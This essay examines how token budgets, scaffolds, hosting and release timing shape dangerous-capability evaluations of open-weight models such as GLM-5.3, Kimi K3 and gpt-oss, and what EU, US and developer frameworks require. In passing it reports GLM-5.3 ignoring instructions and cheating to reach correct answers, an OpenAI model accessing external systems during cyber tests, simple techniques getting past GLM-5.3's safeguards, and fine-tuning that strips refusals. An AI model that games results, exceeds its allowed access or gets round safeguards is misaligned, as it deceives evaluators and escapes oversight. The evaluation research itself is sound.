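This agent gets four times as many turns under CAISI's limit of one million as under the UK's limit of 2.5 million. An agent that writes long reasoning and makes few calls uses up CAISI's budget quickly, while one that makes many brief calls uses up the UK's. The ratio therefore varies by agent, and converting one limit into the other requires knowing how the agent works.

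CAISI sets a third kind of limit on ExploitBench. It allows 300 messages per task, however long the messages are, and uses a scaffold tuned to match the benchmark's official one.

### The case for equal budgets

CAISI says it controlled token budgets and scaffolds across all benchmarks to make the results comparable. Evaluators usually run every model in one scaffold for the same reason. CAISI also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek scored badly.

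Critics reply that equal token budgets don't give models an equal chance, because a model that reasons at length reaches the limit earlier, perhaps while its score is still rising. CAISI's formula puts wordy models at a further disadvantage by counting an output token about four times as much as a new input token. Equal token budgets also don't account for price. AISI estimates that the $85 cost of one 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 would pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed amount of money would compare what each model could do for that amount.

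Plotting progress against tokens used shows both how models compare at any budget up to the limit and whether they are still making progress when they reach it. AISI publishes such a plot for its main network simulation.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

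The second part used The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

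AISI says its set-up probably slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also did not use the developers' own endpoints. In the study, AISI does not say how it ran the weights. If it rented access, the choice of host could have affected the results, since third-party endpoints for GLM-5.2 range from 73% to 100% on the Endpoint Accuracy Index.

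The token budget seems to have mattered less to the comparison. When AISI repeated the short-task test with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. All the models may have scored higher, but the lag didn't change. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of its plan in a long session. A scaffold that manages the session record better could help only with the second problem.

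### Kimi K3 and tests before release

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, so the institutes had to test the model before they could download it. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". As a result, K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings.

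K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). The leading US models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 did so on none. CAISI's report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The three-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so the two runs may have used different settings.

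On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which shows that it can do so under these conditions. Ten runs are too few to tell whether it would usually succeed within a few attempts or whether this success was a matter of luck. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.25% to 44%. If the true rate were 10%, an operator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 44%, six runs would be enough, and at 0.25%, it would take about 1,200.

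The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs. If K3 and the model with six successes were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in seventeen.

These calculations assume that runs are independent and have no consequences. That is true in the simulation, where the network resets before each run, there are no defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness, but an attacker can try many companies and needs only one to be vulnerable.

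The institutes updated the assessment on 12 August, about two weeks after the planned release of the weights, without listing what had changed. The new version still describes the release as planned and bases K3's overall rating on ExploitBench alone. The update therefore did not add the wider set of tests that the weights would have allowed.

### How evaluators tested GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor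 of Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, so an evaluator can often get past a refusal just by changing the prompt.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai reports a similar jump on its model card and attributes all of it to further training of the same base model. Testing GLM-5.2 under different settings would not have revealed the new ability, because it required new weights.

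The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. A count of scenarios completed at least once rises with the number of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with an average success rate. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how it broke rules to get results. Scores that count answers obtained this way as correct are too high.

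Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Its *Open-weight models* summarises a report of 29 October in which the model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An estimate by the UK's AISI implies a price of 46 cents per million tokens for GLM-5.2. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 2.2 billion tokens, more than twenty times what AISI allows for a network attack. A standard test budget may therefore be far below what a motivated operator would spend on one valuable result.

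### How far behind closed models are

Evaluators often express an open-weight model's ability as a lag, the time since closed models first reached the same level. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026, and other estimates are longer.

| Evaluator and date | Basis | Lag |
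|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

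The choice of benchmarks explains some of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months older. On CAISI's set, which includes private tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. Closed models also improve unevenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its July figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match them. The longer lag in October may therefore be real.

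Small errors in a score can change an open-weight model's estimated lag behind closed models by months. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), which came out eight months before it, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before it. If a host lowered K2.6's score by two points, K2.6 would appear to only match GPT-5. Such losses are possible because Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through the third-party hosts Together and Fireworks.

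CAISI's method is less sensitive to single models because it fits a trend. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If a tight budget had cut V4 Pro's success rate on such tasks from 60% to 50%, its rating would be about 70 points too low. The frontier rose by roughly 55 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the budget would have added a little over a month to V4 Pro's measured lag.

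Configuration can also make the lag look too short. If newer closed models gain more from large budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found on some benchmarks, a tight budget holds them back more than it does open-weight models. Using a custom prompt only for the open-weight model has a similar effect, as does testing closed models with their safeguards on. The institutes switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Members of the public can't do that, so the gap between what they can get from closed and open-weight models may be smaller than these figures suggest.

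### What academic papers report

Most academic papers give readers much less information than CAISI does. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or another applied field. They used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight and closed models is 8 points, so the best model in a typical paper is further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model.

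That figure relies partly on dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text state when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller because papers that report dates are more careful in other ways too, or because the estimated dates are too late.

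About half of the abstracts (52.5%) draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models mention whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of those papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and only 6.3% said whether the model had web access.

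Several modest restrictions can add up to a large loss in performance. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together preserve $0.95^9$, or 63%. At 90% each, only 39% remains. They note that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so the true loss may be smaller.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read and classified the papers, because checking them all by hand would have taken too many people. The search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in the areas the researchers checked. They did not rerun any experiments, so the audit can't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning effort, tools and scaffold. For an open-weight model on a hosted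 endpoint, readers would also need the host's name, the numerical precision and the output cap.

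## What risk frameworks and laws require of test conditions

CAISI and AISI choose their own scaffolds and token budgets. Developers of the most capable models have somewhat less freedom. European law requires them to test for serious risks, California requires the largest of them to publish how they do it, and most have adopted their own safety frameworks. These laws and frameworks rarely specify how many tokens or attempts a test should use. They usually describe whose abilities the test should match, such as a determined attacker's, and the tester must work out the settings from that.

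### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that don't adhere to it must demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

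According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Expected use includes the tools and scaffolds that the provider plans for the model and those that people already use with similar models.

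The appendix lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what a tester might adjust, so a signatory could leave one out if the test still matched what misusers can do. Suppose a developer tests a model through its own endpoint, with replies capped at 32,000 tokens and agents stopped after 50 turns, and then releases the weights. A capable attacker would remove both limits, so the developer would have fallen short of the duty even though the Code doesn't mention either number.

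The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". It generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so testing only the public product with its filters on would not be enough. The Code also includes a principle that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available at inference, as far as a provider can reasonably foresee them.

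In its standards for protecting weights from theft, the Code gives figures for one kind of attacker, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19, so €1 million would buy more than 800,000 runs, compared with the ten that AISI gave each model. Nobody would spend the whole sum that way, and the definition doesn't apply to capability tests, but a tester who used it to estimate what misusers can afford would need a far larger budget than is usual.

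Regulators learn much more about test conditions than the public does. Providers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Their report to the AI Office on each model must also explain how they elicited its abilities. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An outside reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a reassuring score came from a test with a tight token limit.

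The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of the pressure they should withstand. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the provider publishes them.

### What developers have promised

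Developers' own frameworks describe the target of a test in similar terms.

| Framework | What tests should approximate | Settings it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The high end of what misusers are likely to achieve | Highest system settings, best available scaffolds, fine-tuning if the weights will be public |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | What a realistic attacker could get from the model | Scaffolds, fine-tuning, expert prompting |
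| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Systems that people are likely to build with the model | Scaffolds and "other augmentations" |
| Meta, February 2025 | What a particular attacker could do with tools already in circulation | Tools and scaffolds |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most explicit of the four about open release. It calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, adapted to the access people will have. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds keep improving. But ailabwatch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework gives little detail about the capability tests. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI used the best scaffold available.

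OpenAI may soon change these rules. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how its practices fit the new laws, which described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

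Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its main models, but in its 2025 policy it told evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, and therefore to test models without safety training. It replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports. Google DeepMind makes a weaker commitment, saying only that it will "seek to" equip models with suitable scaffolds. In its 2025 framework, Meta tied the assessment to how it planned to release the model, which matters more for Meta because it publishes the weights of some of its models.

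None of the four frameworks sets a token budget or a number of attempts. Two companies could both promise to match a realistic attacker, and each could claim to have kept the promise even if one gave its agents 2 million tokens and the other gave its agents 200 million.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have published less about how they test for severe risks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, under which companies assess severe risks before deployment and consider the deployment context. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases its own open-weight models, published a fuller framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. It analyses each risk by the model's capabilities, the likely attacker and the setting the model operates in. An evaluator who followed it would have to treat downloaded weights and a filtered endpoint as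 different settings, even for the same model.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities. They must also summarise the results of these assessments in a report on each new frontier model. A developer that breaks its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

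The law covers both open and hosted release, since making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment. It lets the developer choose the test conditions, including the scaffold and budget, and a summary can comply without mentioning either. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk under it than one that promised to use the best scaffolds.

New York nearly adopted a more specific rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model, combine it with other software or run it with "increased computational resources". It would also have required them to record enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

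### Guidance from NIST and the network of institutes

US federal guidance is advisory. The NIST centre now called CAISSI works with developers through voluntary agreements. In January 2026, under its previous name, it issued NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and intended for technical staff in any organisation that evaluates AI systems.

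The NIST draft recommends that evaluators define their purpose, document the settings, share details of the evaluation and avoid claims that go beyond the results. It lists measuring best-case or worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model can search for the answers. Real attackers have internet access, so misuse tests without it understate what they could do, but allowing it may raise scores because the model looks up the answers. One solution is to allow internet access but use new or private tasks.

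In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton argue that the draft should give more weight to reliability. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the outcomes vary, since an agent that succeeds 70% of the time can fail on any given attempt. Reliability is the right concern for a business that wants to automate its accounts, but an attacker who can easily retry needs much less of it. An agent that fails 70% of the time still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

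The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses hosted endpoints more directly. It warns that hosts may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities" and advises evaluators to record the host and any known details of how it serves the model. Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on, justify that choice and describe any attempts to bypass the safeguards. The guide says grading must be identical for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

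The guide is weakest on agents, where configuration matters most. It leaves tests of agents and safeguards outside its scope, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for scaffolds. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. An evaluator could follow all its advice on question-and-answer tests and still have no guidance on whether to give an agent 2 million tokens or 100 million.

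### Why a host's safeguards don't count for downloadable weights

A company that keeps its weights private can consider its own controls when making a risk decision, such as filtering requests, watching for suspicious accounts, banning users and fixing weaknesses after someone finds them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Downloaded weights come with none of these controls. They do include any refusals the developer trained into the model, but fine-tuning can remove them.

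In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and rated it higher when combined with the company's external risk controls. The higher rating describes DeepSeek's service. Someone who downloads R1 gets only the built-in safety, and can reduce it through training.

Errors in a capability test matter more for open-weight models. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 5% would succeed with its full help, but a tester with a tight token budget measures a success rate of only 1%. The test would then predict 10 successes instead of 50.

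| | Successes expected from the test | Successes in reality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, host blocks 98% of misusers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Downloadable weights, no host to block them | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The test error is the same in both rows, but the host's controls offset most of its effect in the first. These numbers are invented, and they somewhat overstate how much the controls help, because the people who are best at getting past safeguards are probably also the most likely to succeed afterwards. But if the controls work at all, the developer of an open-weight model has to rely more on the capability test than a host does, and has more reason to run it under generous conditions.

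### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company, describes how they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. They first reduced its tendency to refuse. They then trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

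OpenAI's training went beyond lifting an endpoint's limits. It changed the weights, so the results estimate what a skilled attacker could make from the downloaded model. However, OpenAI used its own training system and expertise, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI compared the trained model with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The trained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the trained model without special training. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

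Outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR, saw a draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent. It added results showing how performance changed with more computation at inference. But it did not adopt a recommendation to make repeated attempts at every evaluation and select the best. It had tried this on some evaluations and expected little further gain.

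That objection has some merit. Samadi and colleagues later had the same model write far more programs, which raised its programming-contest score by a third. Laboratory plans are harder to check than programs, so more attempts might raise biology scores less, but the number of attempts could matter a good deal for cyber tasks.

Later open-weight releases involved different steps, such as Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open and the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its planned release. Neither step resolves the question that OpenAI's test addressed, because safety training changes how willing a model is to help but leaves its ability largely intact, and the K3 assessment covered only some of the institutes' cyber tests.

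### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai (2026) released GLM-5.3 in stages. It published strong scores on two cybersecurity tests when it launched the hosted model, and vetted security partners then tested the model during the two weeks before the weights came out. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model improved more at writing exploits than the company had intended. Z.ai had rewarded it for finding security flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew even faster.

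A delay like this gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still change the model or cancel the release. It also gives software companies a little time to prepare. But most of the independent results for GLM-5.3, including those from CAISI, Japan's institute and Epoch AI, came too late to influence the decision. Z.ai's work to strengthen the safeguards also offered limited protection, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques.

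In a staged release, while the developer still controls the weights, outside testers may have only the hosted endpoint, with any caps and restrictions on it. By the time they can run the weights properly, it is too late for their findings to stop the release. Z.ai could avoid this by giving its partners the weights in advance or an endpoint with the same limits as a good local deployment. Two weeks is also short for a full evaluation of agents, because a single attempt can last a day and testers need time to adapt a scaffold before they start the actual evaluation runs.

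### Gains that come after release

Under its framework, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises new tests as methods improve. If a new result is worrying, a developer can tighten controls on a hosted model or withdraw it, but can only warn people about an open-weight model.

A developer of open weights therefore needs a safety margin at the time of release. Suppose it would not release a model that completes some dangerous task in more than 20% of attempts. In the best test today, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts, and better scaffolds add four percentage points a year. The model would reach the 20% limit after two years. A host could retest it every few months and act in time, but a developer who wanted the released weights to stay below the limit for three years would need a result under 8% today.

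Nobody knows how large that margin should be. Changing scaffolds has already moved scores by amounts of this size, such as the 13.6-point difference between two scaffolds for DeepSeek-V3.2, but a difference between existing scaffolds isn't the same as progress over time. Future gains may also vary by task. A new way of managing long sessions might help a great deal with network attacks without improving answers to chemistry questions.

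The concern can also lessen as a model ages. GLM-5.3 replaced GLM-5.2 after two months, and an attacker who wants the best available tool will usually switch to the newer model, so later improvements to the old one make little practical difference. This argument doesn't apply to the latest model, because nobody has released a better one yet.

### How much risk a release adds

Critics of worst-case testing say it should instead measure how much more a group could do after a model's release than before. They argue that a group with the skill to fine-tune a large model and the money to run it for weeks already has other options, including existing open-weight models, search engines and human experts. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this added capability marginal risk and argue that many studies of misuse fail to measure it.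 NTIA took a similar approach in 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

How the comparison model is tested can change the result considerably. Suppose a new model scores 45% on a dangerous task after careful elicitation. The best existing open-weight model scores 30% with default settings but would reach 42% with the same care. The new model adds three percentage points, but a comparison with the default score would suggest fifteen. In the biology comparison in its gpt-oss study, OpenAI similarly trained its own model for the tests but left the others as they were. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little.

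DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm over open-weight models' cyber skills may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in the institutes' exploit tests, while the best closed models often did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells competing models, which is a reason for some caution about his warning. But K3's failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark. The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards. An attacker who can't do that may find a somewhat weaker model without safeguards more useful.

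Small additions can also add up to a large one. If ten releases each raise the best open-weight score by four points, the total increase is 40 points, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Some documents avoid this by fixing the baseline. OpenAI's framework compares biological assistance with the tools available in 2021. California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model, so a developer can't dismiss a danger merely because a rival's model gives the same information.

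The most direct way to measure added risk is an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. The US centre published a draft guide to such studies, NIST SP 2400-801, in November 2026, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and creates no duties. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "AI". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines it using the existing legal definition of AI, so the draft's title does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

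Uplift studies can be limited by the same restrictions as automated tests. If participants use a hosted chatbot that refuses some requests, cuts off long replies and can't run code, the study measures only the help they get from that chatbot. A study meant to inform an open release should give one group the model as a capable operator would run it, with safeguards removed and suitable tools added. The comparison group should have the internet and the best open-weight models already available, set up with equal care. A third group with only the internet would show the total effect of open-weight models, including what earlier releases had already added.
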